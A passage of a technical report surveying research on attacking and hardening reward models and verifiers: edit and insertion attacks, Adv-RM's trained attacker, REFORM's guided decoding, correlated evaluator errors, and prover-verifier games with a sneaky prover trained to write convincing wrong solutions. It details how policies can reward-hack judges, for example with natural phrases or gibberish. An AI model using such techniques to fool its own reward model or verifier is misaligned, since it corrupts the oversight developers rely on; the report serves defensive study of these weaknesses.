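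The researchers inserted unrelated sentences from Wikipedia and a collection of web passages into answers, using different sentences for training and testing. They also had Google's Gemma 3 model paraphrase each answer, then penalised the reward model for the squared difference between its scores for the original and the paraphrase.

The character edits, token swaps and inserted sentences all use the same penalty. If $y$ is an answer and $\tilde{y}$ is the edited version, training adds

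$$w\,\max\big(0,\; r(x,\tilde{y}) - r(x,y)\big)^2$$

to the usual loss, where $w$ sets the strength. This is a squared hinge penalty. It is zero if the edited answer scores the same as the original or lower, and grows with the square of any increase. Suppose the decimal answer to the train question scores 3, and an edited copy scores 3.5. With $w$ at 0.5, the value that Tamber and colleagues used for character edits at medium strength, the penalty is 0.125. If the copy scores 4, the penalty is 0.5. If it scores 2.5, there is no penalty, because the judge is free to mark damaged text down. The paraphrase penalty works in both directions, since a faithful rewording should be neither better nor worse.

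The penalty doesn't label any answer as bad. A correct answer with a typing error can still beat "about two hours", as long as it doesn't beat the same answer without the error. This makes the training less likely to teach a judge to reject good answers. The penalty assumes that an edit won't improve an answer, which is sometimes false. If the right answer is 95 minutes and a wrong answer says 59, swapping the two digits corrects it. Such corrections must be rare among random edits, but they are harder to dismiss when a search makes dozens of edits to the same answer.

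### The size of the attack

Tamber and colleagues tested the reward models on RewardBench 2, a benchmark in which each prompt has one good answer and three bad ones. They attacked the bad answers, and an attack succeeded if the edited answer outscored the good one. At each step, the search tried 16 edits to each of 16 versions of the answer and kept the best for the next step. It ran for up to 512 steps, so it could score about 131,000 versions of a single answer.

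They had a good reason for such a large budget. With a smaller search, character and word edits fooled an ordinary retrieval model 72% of the time and a model trained heavily on such edits only 9% of the time. A search with sixteen times the budget raised those figures to 99.7% and 78%. The training had mostly delayed successful attacks, though it had looked like a nearly complete defence. Reports of a judge's attack success rate should therefore also give the size of the attack.

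The choice of prompts, by contrast, probably makes the judges look harder to fool. The researchers dropped every prompt on which any of their models already preferred a bad answer, then sampled 100 from the rest. This makes the comparison fair, since every judge starts out right on all 100. But an ordinary reward model of this size gets only about 65% of RewardBench 2 right, so these prompts are among the easier ones. Attacks would probably need fewer edits on harder prompts, where the good answer leads by less.

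The results for the reward model are below. The number in brackets is the average number of steps, counting each failed attack as 512 steps. All training is at medium strength. The combined method leaves out paraphrases because they helped so little on their own.

| Training method | Character and word edits | Gradient-guided swaps | Masked-model swaps | Inserted sentences |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
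| None | 93.3% (98) | 95.3% (94) | 99.3% (49) | 2.33% |
| Character and word edits | 67.0% (256) | 88.0% (176) | 96.0% (71) | 1.79% |
| Gradient-guided swaps | 73.7% (226) | 68.3% (258) | 97.0% (76) | 2.04% |
| Perturbed embeddings | 89.0% (148) | 92.7% (123) | 98.0% (66) | 1.99% |
| Inserted sentences | 85.0% (163) | 92.0% (142) | 97.7% (74) | 0.03% |
| Paraphrases | 92.7% (128) | 94.0% (118) | 98.7% (61) | 2.23% |
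| Combined | 62.7% (276) | 64.7% (272) | 97.0% (83) | 0.03% |

Combined training cut the success rate of character and word edits from 93.3% to 62.7%. Successful attacks also took longer, needing about 68 steps against the ordinary reward model and 136 against the combined one.

The low success rates for inserted sentences aren't comparable with the rates for the other attacks, because the researchers tested this attack differently. They added a random sentence to the good answer, without searching for one that worked, and counted any rise in score as a success. Even at a rate of 2.33%, someone who tried 100 sentences would have about a 90% chance of finding one that raises the score, if successes were independent. At 0.03% the chance is about 3%, so this is the only attack that training came close to eliminating.

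### Attacks outside the training list

The masked-model swaps are the test of generalisation, because none of the training methods used them. In these swaps, a language model trained to fill in missing words proposed replacements that fit the surrounding text. Training rarely stopped the attack, which fooled the ordinary reward model 99.3% of the time and the combined one 97.0% of the time. But successful attacks took longer, about 70 steps against the combined model compared with about 45 against the ordinary one.

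That 97% probably overstates the failure, because 70 well-fitting swaps may change what a bad answer says. In one of the paper's examples, a response that helps with a harmful request ends up, after 195 swaps, remarking that such content is illegal. Tamber and colleagues acknowledge that a higher score may sometimes be reasonable after a single swap. The case for a higher score is stronger after many swaps, as the label assigned automatically by the rule becomes less reliable.

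Protection did spread between attacks that resemble each other. Training on gradient-guided swaps lowered the success rate of character and word edits from 93.3% to 73.7%, although the model had never trained on such edits. At high strength, the same training lowered that rate to 30.3%, well below the rate with the combined method at medium strength, and lowered the success rate of masked-model swaps to 89.7%. A developer could get more protection by training on one method at higher strength, so the medium-strength results don't show the most protection that training on rule-made answers can give.

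Robustness carried over much less between edits and insertions. None of the training methods that change existing words did much against inserted sentences, and perturbing the embeddings at low or high strength raised the success rate of inserted sentences to about 4%. In rerankers, which sort search results, training on inserted sentences slightly raised the success rate of character and word edits, from 94.2% to 96.2%. Similarly, General-Verifier resisted almost all the new phrases that Li and colleagues tried, but a different kind of attack, which imitated the layout of its prompt, succeeded on 32% of MATH questions.

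Training on ordinary data can sometimes protect a judge as well as training on rule-made attacks. Tamber and colleagues also tested Skywork-Reward-V2, a family of reward models whose developers used 26 million preference pairs and, as far as is known, no adversarial training. Character and word edits fooled the 3-billion-parameter version 57.3% of the time, slightly less than the 62.7% for the combined model. But they fooled the 8-billion-parameter version 84.0% of the time, so neither more data nor a larger model reliably protects against these edits. Inserted sentences fooled the combined model 0.03% of the time, compared with 0.56% for Skywork-Reward-V2.

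How much the remaining weaknesses matter depends on whether a policy would write the text that exploits them. Li and colleagues measured how likely a language model was to produce different kinds of attack. The model's perplexity was between 1 and 100 for the most natural of their phrases, meaning it was about as uncertain as if it were choosing each token from that many equally likely options. For phrases found by gradient search, it was between a million and a hundred million.

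A three-token phrase with a perplexity of 10 has a probability of about one in a thousand, so a policy would write it about eight times in 8,000 answers. At a perplexity of a million, the probability is one in $10^{18}$, and the policy would almost certainly never write it. The KL penalty also favors the likelier phrase. With $\beta$ at 0.1, the penalty is about 0.7 for always writing the likelier phrase and about 4.1 for always writing the other, compared with a reward of 1 for fooling a verifier.

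On this reasoning, a reward model's weakness to hundreds of scrambled characters matters mainly when a person is attacking it, for example to promote a web page in search results. Short, natural phrases are the greater danger in reinforcement learning, and they are also the attacks for which a known list is least useful in predicting what it is missing. By the same any-phrase measure, Master-RM's false acceptance rate on MATH was zero for the phrases its developers had tested and 9.6% for those they had not.

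## How can a generator be trained to find a judge's mistakes?

A trained attacker can find mistakes that nobody thought to write a rule for. The obvious way to get one, training a policy on the judge's score for too long, worked poorly when Bukharin and colleagues tried it as a baseline. They ran reinforcement learning against a reward model for three times as many steps as gave the best policy, and the resulting attacker had a success rate of only 7.6% on test prompts. The policy often wrote good answers with small quirks, such as too much formatting, so training for a high score alone was not enough to make it write bad ones.

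The Adv-RM method adds a second reward model. The attacker's reward is highest when the target model gives its answer a high score and the second model gives it a low one.

### The attacker's reward in Adv-RM

Adv-RM first rescales both reward models so that their scores have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The attacker starts as an ordinary chat model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The simplest reward would be the gap between the two scores, as long as the target's score stays above some threshold. But two models can both rate an answer highly and still differ on how highly, so Bukharin and colleagues gave the second model's score a much larger weight:

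$$R_{\text{adv}}(x,y) = \begin{cases} r_1(x,y) - \lambda\, r_2(x,y) & \text{if } r_1(x,y) > T(x) \\ r_1(x,y) - 25 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here $r_1$ is the target's score, $r_2$ is the second model's score, and $\lambda$ is the weight, set to 8, 10 or 12. The threshold $T(x)$ is the target's average score for the starting model's answers to the same prompt, so an attack has to beat a typical answer. An answer that scores below the threshold gets a penalty of 25.

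Suppose the weight is 10, the threshold is 0.5, and the attacker writes four answers to one prompt:

| Target's score | Second model's score | Attacker's reward | Reward minus the average of the other three |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.5 | −2 | 21.5 | +34.6 |
| 0.9 | 0.3 | −2.1 | +3.2 |
| 1.5 | 1.4 | −12.5 | −10.7 |
| 0.2 | any | −24.8 | −27.1 |

The last column determines what the attacker learns. Adv-RM trains the attacker with RLOO (REINFORCE leave-one-out), an algorithm that samples several answers to a prompt and compares each one's reward with the average of the rest. Training makes the first answer much more likely. It makes the third less likely, even though the target scores it just as highly as the first, because the second model also scores it highly.

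The large weight on the second model's score steers the attacker towards answers which that model rates poorly. Suppose one answer scores 4 with the target and 1.5 with the second model, and another scores 0.6 and −1.5. Equal weights would favour the first answer because its gap is larger, 2.5 against 2.1, even though both models rate it well above average. With a weight of 10 on the second model's score, the rewards are −11 and 15.6, so the attacker learns to write answers like the second.

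The threshold prevents the opposite problem. Without the threshold, an answer that scores −1 with the target and −4 with the second model would earn 39, far more than the successful attack in the table. The attacker would then learn to write answers that get low scores from both models and so fool neither.

Bukharin and colleagues removed parts of the method in an ablation, and the results fit this reasoning. They counted an attack as successful if the target scored it above average and a simulated gold evaluator scored it more than 1.96 standard deviations below average. The full method succeeded 92.9% of the time on its training prompts. The rate fell to zero without the threshold, 16.4% without the unequal weights, and 73.3% without a filter that Adv-RM applies to the attacker's output.

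### From attacks to training pairs

The filter selects the answers that go into the judge's training data. An answer must score above the threshold with the target, and its weighted gap, $r_1 - \lambda r_2$, must be more than 1.96 standard deviations above the average for the starting model's answers. If the two models' scores correlate at 0.8 on ordinary answers, the standard deviation of the gap is $\sqrt{1 + 100 - 16}$, or about 9.2. The answer with a reward of 21.5 is then 2.3 standard deviations above average and passes. An answer with scores of 1.5 and −1 has a gap of 11.5, which is 1.2 standard deviations above average, so Adv-RM discards it.

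Each remaining attack becomes the rejected answer in a pair. The preferred answer comes from the starting model. To avoid preferring a poor answer, Adv-RM picks one that the target scores above the average for that model's answers to the prompt. The target still scores the attack higher, so it currently ranks every pair incorrectly.

Bukharin and colleagues used this process to produce the roughly 1,000 pairs they added to the preference data. For the second round, they trained a new attacker against the retrained reward model.

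Adding more than about 1,000 pairs worsened the policies later trained on the reward model. The researchers suspect that the attacks are so alike that using many of them leads to overfitting. A trained attacker is prone to this because reinforcement learning rewards it for repeating a trick that works. Omni-Judge had a similar problem when one type of phrase dominated the collection that Li and colleagues found.

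These attacks stopped working after two rounds, but Tamber and colleagues point out that the Adv-RM experiments did not include standard attacks, such as word swaps, on the retrained models.

### How often the attacks succeeded

In the simulated setting, a 70-billion-parameter reward model served as the gold evaluator and labelled the preference data. Bukharin and colleagues trained the target and the second model on those labels. Both had 8 billion parameters and differed only in the random order of their training data. Adv-RM made four attempts at each of 128 test prompts and submitted the one with the largest weighted gap. It succeeded on every prompt, even by the strict criterion.

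TextFooler, an older attack that replaces words with synonyms, succeeded 18.8% of the time under the ordinary criterion, which requires only that the two evaluators rank a pair in opposite orders. It never succeeded under the strict criterion. Small wording changes rarely make a decent answer terrible, so they rarely produce the kind of pair Adv-RM needs.

The researchers then attacked three large public reward models that did well on RewardBench, a standard test. To judge the results, four people compared 50 pairs of answers for each method without knowing which method had produced which answer. Two large language models, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 405B, also compared pairs from 128 prompts, and a preference counted only if it stayed the same when the two answers were swapped.

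| Target and attack | People | DeepSeek-R1 | Llama 405B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Skywork 27B, Adv-RM | 100% | 99% | 99% |
| Skywork 27B, TextFooler | 20% | 56% | 2% |
| Nemotron 70B, Adv-RM | 83% | 71% | 24% |
| Nemotron 70B, TextFooler | 13% | 27% | 1% |
| Nemotron 340B, Adv-RM | 79% | 76% | 82% |
| Nemotron 340B, TextFooler | 18% | 38% | 2% |

The human ratings are the most trustworthy column, although with 50 pairs their standard errors are up to about 6 points. Adv-RM was four to six times as successful as TextFooler by these ratings. An attacker with 8 billion parameters fooled a reward model with 340 billion.

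Adv-RM's only low figure is the 24% from Llama 405B on Nemotron 70B. Bukharin and colleagues suggest that the attacks may also fool the language models used as evaluators. This is plausible because Nemotron 70B is built on a Llama model, so the two could share mistakes. But Llama 405B also scored TextFooler much lower than people did, so it may have been less likely to call one answer worse.

The attackers found a different weakness in each reward model. Skywork 27B gave high scores to answers that just repeated the prompt, Nemotron 70B to long answers with gibberish in the middle, and Nemotron 340B to answers without punctuation. A person could have written a rule for any of these, but would have had to guess which rule suited which model.

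Attacks also transferred poorly between reward models. Transfer was weak when Skywork 27B was involved and absent between the two Nemotron models. The method partly explains this. The attackers for Skywork 27B and Nemotron 340B were trained to write answers that a second reward model, Nemotron 70B, scores badly, so those answers were unlikely to fool it too. The weak transfer therefore shows that each model has its own mistakes, but it is poor evidence of how many mistakes the models share.

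### When disagreement is a good label

Adv-RM relies on disagreement between the two reward models for its training labels and never checks those labels against a gold evaluator. This disagreement predicted the gold score well among the attacker's answers but hardly at all among ordinary ones.

One reason for the difference is that ordinary answers to a prompt are fairly similar in quality, so when two reward models score them slightly differently, the gap comes mostly from chance differences in the models' training. The attacker's answers vary much more in quality. Bukharin and colleagues checked that the target's scores were similar in both sets, so the larger gaps came mainly from lower scores by the second model, which matched real drops in quality. They conclude that disagreement is useful for finding attacks, but that penalising every small disagreement while training a policy may only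 add noise.

With a weight of 10, the weighted gap is mostly the second model's score with its sign reversed. In effect, Adv-RM uses the second reward model to label the answers, but only when its score is extreme. That score could be the mistaken one, and the attacker gets the same reward for a good answer that the second model badly underrates as for a bad answer that the target overrates.

In practice, bad answers seem to be much easier to find, presumably because there are far more ways to write something strange and useless than something strange and excellent. The human ratings support this. People failed to confirm 21% of the attacks on Nemotron 340B, but that figure includes pairs they considered equally good, so the share of reversed labels was probably lower. That share is still worth checking, because a mislabelled answer strongly affects a reward model.

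A worse problem is an error that both models make. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, prove that no comparison of the judges' scores can reveal it. Leaving out any constant offset, they write each judge's score as the answer's true quality plus an error:

$$r_j = q + e_j$$

If the true quality were 5 points lower and every judge's error 5 points higher, all the scores would be the same. Suppose both reward models give a score of 3 to the answer that treats train times as decimals. The answer might deserve a 3, or it might deserve a −2 and both models are wrong by 5. Only an outside standard could settle which, because the models agree in either case.

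Afrin and Shihab also show how misleading low disagreement can be. Suppose $J$ judges have errors with the same variance $\sigma^2$ and an average correlation of $\rho$. If disagreement means the average squared distance of the scores from their mean, then

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{disagreement}] = \sigma^2\,\frac{J-1}{J}(1-\rho), \qquad \mathrm{Var}(\text{error of the mean}) = \sigma^2\left(\frac{1}{J} + \frac{J-1}{J}\rho\right)$$

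If two judges have unrelated errors, their disagreement and the variance of their average score's error are both $0.5\sigma^2$. If the errors have a correlation of 0.9, disagreement falls tenfold to $0.05\sigma^2$, while the variance of the average score's error nearly doubles to $0.95\sigma^2$. Adding more judges of the same kind hardly helps, since with ten of them the variance is still $0.91\sigma^2$.

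Adv-RM's simulated experiment is close to this bad case, because its two reward models were trained from the same starting model on the same data. A second model from another developer would probably share fewer of the first model's errors, but it would still share some. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) trained a policy on school arithmetic using the combined judgments of several evaluators. The policy's accuracy improved at first and later fell, while its reward kept rising, as had happened with a single evaluator. The policy had apparently found tricks that worked on all the evaluators.

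Adv-RM's reward trains the attacker to avoid answers that both reward models overrate. In the earlier table, the answer that both models scored highly earned −12.5, whether it was excellent or a deception that worked on both. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, refusals that cited an invented usage policy fooled both the distilled judges and gpt-oss-120b. Adv-RM would also penalize these refusals if both of its reward models overrated them. When the attacks stop working, the two reward models may simply have come to make the same mistakes.

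### Guided decoding in REFORM

REFORM, which Pathmanathan and Huang (2026) describe in *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, uses the reward model's own scores to guide a language model as it writes. It needs neither a second reward model nor an attacker trained by reinforcement learning. Each answer's label depends on which of two language models wrote it. One is trained to write the kind of answers people prefer, and the other is trained on the same preference data with every pair reversed, so it writes the kind people reject.

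REFORM looks for two kinds of mistake. To find a good answer that scores too low, it starts with the model trained on the normal preferences. At each step, that model proposes its five most likely next tokens, and the reward model scores the unfinished answer with each of them added. REFORM then favours the token with the lowest value of

$$r(x,\, y_{<i},\, y_i) - \alpha \log \pi(y_i \mid x,\, y_{<i})$$

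where $y_{<i}$ is the answer so far, $y_i$ is the proposed token, $\pi$ is the language model and $\alpha$ is the weight given to fluency. The second term makes unlikely tokens less attractive, so that the search doesn't drift into nonsense.

Suppose the model is refusing a dangerous request and has written "That is". It gives "dangerous" a probability of 0.6 and "DANGEROUS" a probability of 0.05, and the reward model scores them 1.0 and −0.5. With $\alpha$ at 0.1, the totals are 1.05 and −0.20, so the search favours the capitals, which have the lower total. The answer still refuses the request, but its score has dropped. Over a whole answer, choices like this can bring the score below that of a harmful reply.

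REFORM looks for bad answers that score too high by starting with the model trained on reversed preferences and favouring tokens that raise the score. Only this half of the method produces deceptive answers as this report defines them.

Reward models are trained on complete answers, so using them to score unfinished ones is an approximation. An ideal search would estimate the final score for every possible continuation, but that would take far too much computation. Earlier work on guided decoding found that scores for partial answers are a usable substitute.

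*Reward Models Can Improve Themselves* (Pathmanathan and Huang, 2025), the first version of the paper, gives the details. The researchers used two sets of preference data about helpful and harmless answers, Anthropic's HH and PKU's BeaverTails, and applied the search to the 5% of training pairs with the lowest loss, which the reward model already separates most confidently. By the usual formula, these pairs have little effect on the model's weights, but the researchers cite their own earlier work in which such pairs strongly influenced training. The pairs are also a demanding test, because if the two scores are 4 points apart, a new version of one answer has to change that answer's score by more than 4 points to reverse the order.

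A filter keeps a rewritten good answer only if it scores below the original rejected answer, and a rewritten bad answer only if it scores above the original preferred one. REFORM adds these pairs to the training data in the correct order and retrains the reward model from scratch. Fine-tuning the old model on the new pairs alone lowered its ordinary accuracy much more than retraining did.

### What the guided search found

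Pathmanathan and Huang compared REFORM with two simpler ways of producing such answers. In the first, they asked a language model to change an answer at random. In the second, they asked it to change a particular attribute that might influence the score. They measured how readable the results were and how often the reward model misjudged them. They also had Google's Gemini rate whether a good answer was still good and a bad one still bad.

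REFORM did better than both methods at finding good answers that score too low. In one example, a refusal to help with a cyberattack contained odd capitals and misspellings. The reward model gave it −1.2 but gave 2.1 to a reply that explained how to carry out the attack.

REFORM was no better than the simpler methods at finding bad answers that score too high. It did find some, such as a misspelled set of instructions for stealing personal data that scored 6.0, while the original preferred answer scored 3.4. But its coverage was lower for this kind of mistake. Offering ten or more tokens at each step, instead of five, uncovered more mistakes but made the text less readable, so the researchers stayed with five. Missing bad answers that score well is a significant limitation for preventing reward hacking, since a policy can increase its reward by producing them.

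The search, like Adv-RM's attackers, found weaknesses that varied by model. In a workshop version of the paper, Pathmanathan and Huang report that the search exploited a weakness involving several languages in a reward model built on Qwen 2.5 14B, but not in one built on Mistral 7B.

Retraining on the new pairs made the reward models more robust by 35–45% on average, according to the published version. The tests added length, capitals, repeated words or misspellings to the preferred answer and measured how often the reward model stopped preferring it. Robustness improved against all of these changes except capitals. A judge could improve on this measure by rejecting fewer good answers with odd features, without becoming any harder to fool with bad answers.

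### Cost and assumptions

Most of the extra compute in Adv-RM goes to training the attacker. Each round takes about 192 GPU-hours for the attacker and another 32 for the new reward model. An ordinary run, with one reward model and one policy, takes 224 GPU-hours. Adding two rounds of Adv-RM brings the total to 672, three times as much.

REFORM avoids these reinforcement-learning runs. Pathmanathan and Huang describe its decoding time as comparable to that of ordinary guided decoding, which is still slower than unguided generation. With five candidates at each step, a 512-token answer needs up to 2,560 scores from the reward model. REFORM also needs two language models to supply its labels, although developers can guide these models during generation instead of training them. Searching only 5% of the pairs, or about 2,100 of the 42,537 in the HH data, limits the total computation.

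Both methods can work with only the reward model's scores, not its weights, but they make different assumptions about labels. Adv-RM assumes that the second reward model does not make the same mistake as the target. REFORM assumes that an answer is as good as the model that wrote it would normally produce, even though the reward model influenced the choice of every word.

The second assumption is doubtful, because developers normally use guided decoding to improve a model's answers. If the reward model is mostly right, steering a badly behaved model towards high scores may produce answers that deserve them, but REFORM would still label them as bad. Similarly, the search can lower a good answer's score by making the answer worse, and REFORM would still label it as good. Limiting the choice to five likely tokens reduces this risk, and Gemini's ratings measured it, but the filter that selects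 the training pairs uses only the reward model's scores. Pathmanathan and Huang suggest that people could label the new answers before training, but this would restore some of the expense the method was designed to avoid.

The assumption is easier to defend for harmful requests, where a model trained on reversed preferences has a clear way to answer badly. It would be weaker for arithmetic, because such a model can still reach the correct answer of 95 minutes.

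Both searches also stay close to text that a language model would normally write. *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* (Zhang, Huo and colleagues, 2026) removed that limit by scrambling an attacker's tokens before a leading reward model scored them. After training, all 800 of the attacker's nonsensical outputs scored higher than GPT-5's answers to the same prompts, while random tokens never did.

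## How does the training change when correct answers are known?

When every question comes with an answer key, a program can check whether each attack is a wrong answer. Adv-RM and REFORM have to infer that an attack is a bad answer, either from a second reward model's score or from which model wrote it. With an answer key, developers can reward an attacker directly for being wrong. They can also give the judge equal numbers of right and wrong answers, so that it doesn't learn to reject everything the attacker writes.

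### The prover-verifier game

*Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (Anil, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) introduced a game in which a powerful but untrusted model, the prover, tries to convince a weaker but trusted model, the verifier, of an answer to a yes-or-no question, whether or not that answer is right. The idea comes from complexity theory, which studies how a limited checker can rely on a much stronger party it doesn't trust.

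At OpenAI, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) adapted the game to school arithmetic in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*. Their prover is one language model with two prompts, one for a helpful role and one for a sneaky role. In both roles it should write solutions that the verifier scores highly, but the helpful role's solutions should be correct and the sneaky role's should be wrong. The verifier reads the problem and the solution but not the reference answer.

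In theory, the verifier's payoff is its classification loss with the sign reversed, averaged over the two roles:

$$R_V = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_x\big[\ell\big(v(x,h),\,c(x,h)\big) + \ell\big(v(x,s),\,c(x,s)\big)\big]$$

Here $h$ and $s$ are the helpful and sneaky solutions to problem $x$, $v$ is the verifier's score between 0 and 1, $c$ is 1 if the solution's answer matches the key and 0 otherwise, and the loss $\ell$ is zero only when $v$ equals $c$. The prover always gets a higher reward for a solution that fits its role than for one that doesn't, and among solutions that fit, the reward increases with the verifier's score.

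OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024) includes sneaky solutions to the same problem from different training rounds. Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna, so the father is 45. A sneaky solution from the first round correctly gave Shawna's age as 9 but calculated 5 × 9 as 36. A sneaky solution from the third round multiplied Aliya's age by five instead of three, which made Shawna 15 and her father 75. Its multiplication is all correct, so a verifier can catch the mistake only by comparing the working with the question.

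Suppose the verifier scores four solutions as below. The reward that worked best in practice first subtracts the average score, here 1.0, from each score. A solution at or below the average earns −1. A solution above the average earns the difference if it fits the role, and loses that amount if it doesn't.

| Father's age in the solution | Verifier's score | Score minus average | Reward in the sneaky role | Reward in the helpful role |
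| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 75 (wrong multiplier) | 2.0 | 1.0 | +1.0 | −1.0 |
| 45 (correct) | 1.6 | 0.6 | −0.6 | +0.6 |
| 36 (wrong product) | 0.6 | −0.4 | −1 | −1 |
| 15 (skips Shawna) | −0.2 | −1.2 | −1 | −1 |

Training therefore makes the sneaky prover more likely to use wrong multipliers, and the helpful prover more likely to write solutions like the correct one.

The verifier then has to learn to catch the new trick. Kirchner and colleagues set aside half of the problems for the verifier, so the sneaky prover tries the same trick on those, and its solutions are labelled right or wrong using the answer key. The verifier trains on pairs of right and wrong solutions with the Bradley-Terry loss, so it learns most from pairs it ranks in the wrong order, such as 75 above 45. Both models restart from their original weights each round, and only the verifier's training data changes, as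 solutions from new provers are added to the old ones.

### Why the verifier moves first

In the theoretical game, the verifier first commits to a way of scoring, chosen based on how the prover will best respond to it in each role. The result is a Stackelberg equilibrium with the verifier as leader. Anil and colleagues found that versions of the game with this order of play have the desired equilibria.

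The order matters because a verifier that moves second can succeed with a narrow rule. If the sneaky prover had to commit first to slips such as 5 × 9 = 36, a verifier that only redid the multiplication would make no mistakes, even though it would also accept 75. But if the verifier commits to that rule first, the sneaky prover can respond with 75, so the verifier needs a rule that works against the prover's best response. Mądry and colleagues' formula for images has the same order.

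A successful verifier is complete, meaning that it accepts good proofs, and sound, meaning that it rejects bad ones, whoever writes them. Either property alone is easy to achieve, by accepting everything or rejecting everything. Kirchner and colleagues prove that if the prover can produce any possible solution, an equilibrium with the verifier as leader exists exactly when both properties hold and the helpful prover is always right.

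A verifier that moves first should be sound at equilibrium. A perfect verifier would have no loss, so the equilibrium verifier must have none either. If it gave even a little credit to some wrong solution, the sneaky prover's best response would be to write that solution, and the verifier would have a loss. This argument assumes that a perfect verifier is among the available choices, which may be false for a small model. Training by gradient descent also doesn't guarantee an equilibrium.

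A verifier may also have to reject many valid steps while learning to be perfectly sound. *Verify to Amplify* (Balcan, Blum and colleagues, 2026) studies a verifier that checks reasoning one step at a time and learns the right verdict after each decision. Suppose there are 1,000 kinds of step and exactly one is invalid. A verifier that must never accept an invalid step has to reject each kind until it learns that the kind is valid, so it may wrongly reject 999 good steps. A verifier allowed one false acceptance can accept everything until it makes that mistake, then reject only the invalid kind. Balcan and colleagues prove that the gap can be this large in general, and they work out the best possible trade-off for any limit on false acceptances.

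### The accuracy cost of checkable solutions

Kirchner and colleagues used models from the GPT-4 family, and their main verifier had about a thousandth of the prover's pretraining compute. To test a verifier, they trained new attackers that had only the sneaky role and counted the reinforcement-learning steps each one needed to fool it. This number generally rose over five rounds. Attackers could still fool the main verifier until the fourth round. After the initial round, no attacker fooled a verifier with a hundredth of the prover's compute within 8,000 steps.

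A larger verifier was not always better. A verifier as large as the prover did not become more robust in later rounds, possibly because the sneaky prover could more easily predict the mistakes of a model similar to itself. Training became unstable with a verifier ten times smaller than the main one. The researchers could not rule out poorly chosen settings as the cause in either case.

The reward also mattered. The researchers tried one that gave the sneaky prover the verifier's score for any wrong answer and −2 for any right one. The solution that gives 36 would then earn 0.6 instead of −1, so the prover gains by being wrong even when it isn't convincing. Under this reward, the number of steps attackers needed to succeed fell between the first and third rounds instead of rising. The researchers suspect that the helpful and sneaky roles quickly settled into different styles, so the verifier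 could tell them apart without checking the arithmetic. Omni-Judge might have used the same shortcut to reject any answer containing a known phrase.

The prover could also learn to fool the verifier without being assigned to. In another version, it had no assigned role and was rewarded only for the verifier's score, as in ordinary reinforcement learning, until the accuracy of its solutions fell below 20%. The next verifier then trained on the prover's solutions, labelled right or wrong using the answer key. Later verifiers generally took longer to hack, but they only sometimes got better at resisting provers that were assigned to deceive them.

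The project mainly aimed to make solutions easier for people to check. When the researchers trained a prover only for correct answers, its solutions became long and eventually almost unreadable. OpenAI reported that contractors with 45 seconds per solution made nearly twice as many errors judging these solutions as they did judging less optimised ones. The helpful prover's solutions stayed as easy to judge as the starting model's.

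The helpful prover gained only about half as much accuracy as a prover trained on correctness alone. The paper calls this loss of accuracy in exchange for readability a legibility tax. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) puts the accuracies at 60% for the helpful prover and 80% for training on correctness alone.

### Separating solving from explaining

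Kirchner and colleagues suggested that one model could find the answer and a second could write it up in a form that is easy to check. Kim and Lee built this in February 2026. They first train a solver for correctness alone and then freeze it. A faithful translator rewrites the solver's solution as a convincing proof of the same answer. A sneaky translator gets the correct answer as input so that it can avoid it, and writes a convincing proof of a wrong one. The verifier learns to tell right answers from wrong ones in both translators' output.

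In their theorem, the verifier again moves first. The game is in equilibrium exactly when the translator always keeps the solver's answer and the verifier accepts every translation whose answer is correct and accepts no wrong solution. The solver can still be wrong. If it wrongly answers that Shawna's father is 36, the translator has to write a solution that gives 36, and the verifier has to reject it. The earlier definition of completeness required a prover that was always right, so it mixed skill at solving problems with skill at explaining them.

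The reward used in practice differs from the theory in one way. When the solver is wrong, the faithful translator loses reward for writing an especially convincing solution, whereas in the theoretical game it would gain reward.

The experiments used Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters for the solver and translators, and Qwen2 with 1.5 billion for the verifier. On 1,024 test problems in school arithmetic, the accuracies were:

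| Model | Accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| Starting model | 9.6% |
| Solver trained for correctness | 57.0% |
| Solver with faithful translator | 56.9% |
| Ordinary prover-verifier game | 22.3% |

The translator lowered accuracy by the equivalent of one test question. Accuracy was bound to stay close to the solver's, though, because the translator kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time. The evidence that the new solutions are easier to check is weak. The sneaky translator needed more steps to fool the verifier in the second round than in the first, and the faithful translator's solutions generally became shorter and more structured, but Kim and Lee did not test the solutions on people. They also acknowledge that their ordinary game may have done badly partly because its prover could not reason before writing the proof.

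### Critics and verifiers that train alongside a generator

With a sneaky prover, the label applies to the whole solution. *SPC* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) applies the same idea to single reasoning steps, which have no answer key. A sneaky generator rewrites a correct step to include a mistake, and a critic tries to detect it. The winner gets a reward of 1 and the loser gets −1.

The labels come from a third model, the solver, which completes the solution several times from the original step and several times from the altered one. The altered step counts as wrong if the solver reached the known answer at least 75% of the time before the change and never after it. For example, if "Shawna is 9" becomes "Shawna is 15", a solver that builds on the altered step will keep getting 75. The label measures correctness only indirectly, since a mistake that the solver corrects doesn't count as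 wrong, while a true but confusing step might. The critic's initial training used human labels from PRM800K, a set of marked reasoning steps.

After two rounds, the critic's accuracy on ProcessBench, a benchmark of human-marked math solutions, had risen from 70.8% to 77.7%. Results on two other benchmarks separate completeness from soundness. DeltaBench contains much longer reasoning than the critic's training data did.

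| Critic | PRM800K: correct steps accepted | PRM800K: wrong steps caught | DeltaBench: correct steps accepted | DeltaBench: wrong steps caught |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before the game | 67.8% | 74.2% | 45.9% | 64.0% |
| After one round | 59.4% | 86.1% | 68.4% | 49.3% |
| After two rounds | 74.8% | 76.9% | 68.2% | 52.8% |

On PRM800K, the first round made the critic stricter, and the second restored the balance. On DeltaBench, the critic's average accuracy rose from 54.9% to 60.5%, but only because it accepted more correct steps. It caught fewer wrong steps than before the game, even though the game was meant to teach it to catch them.

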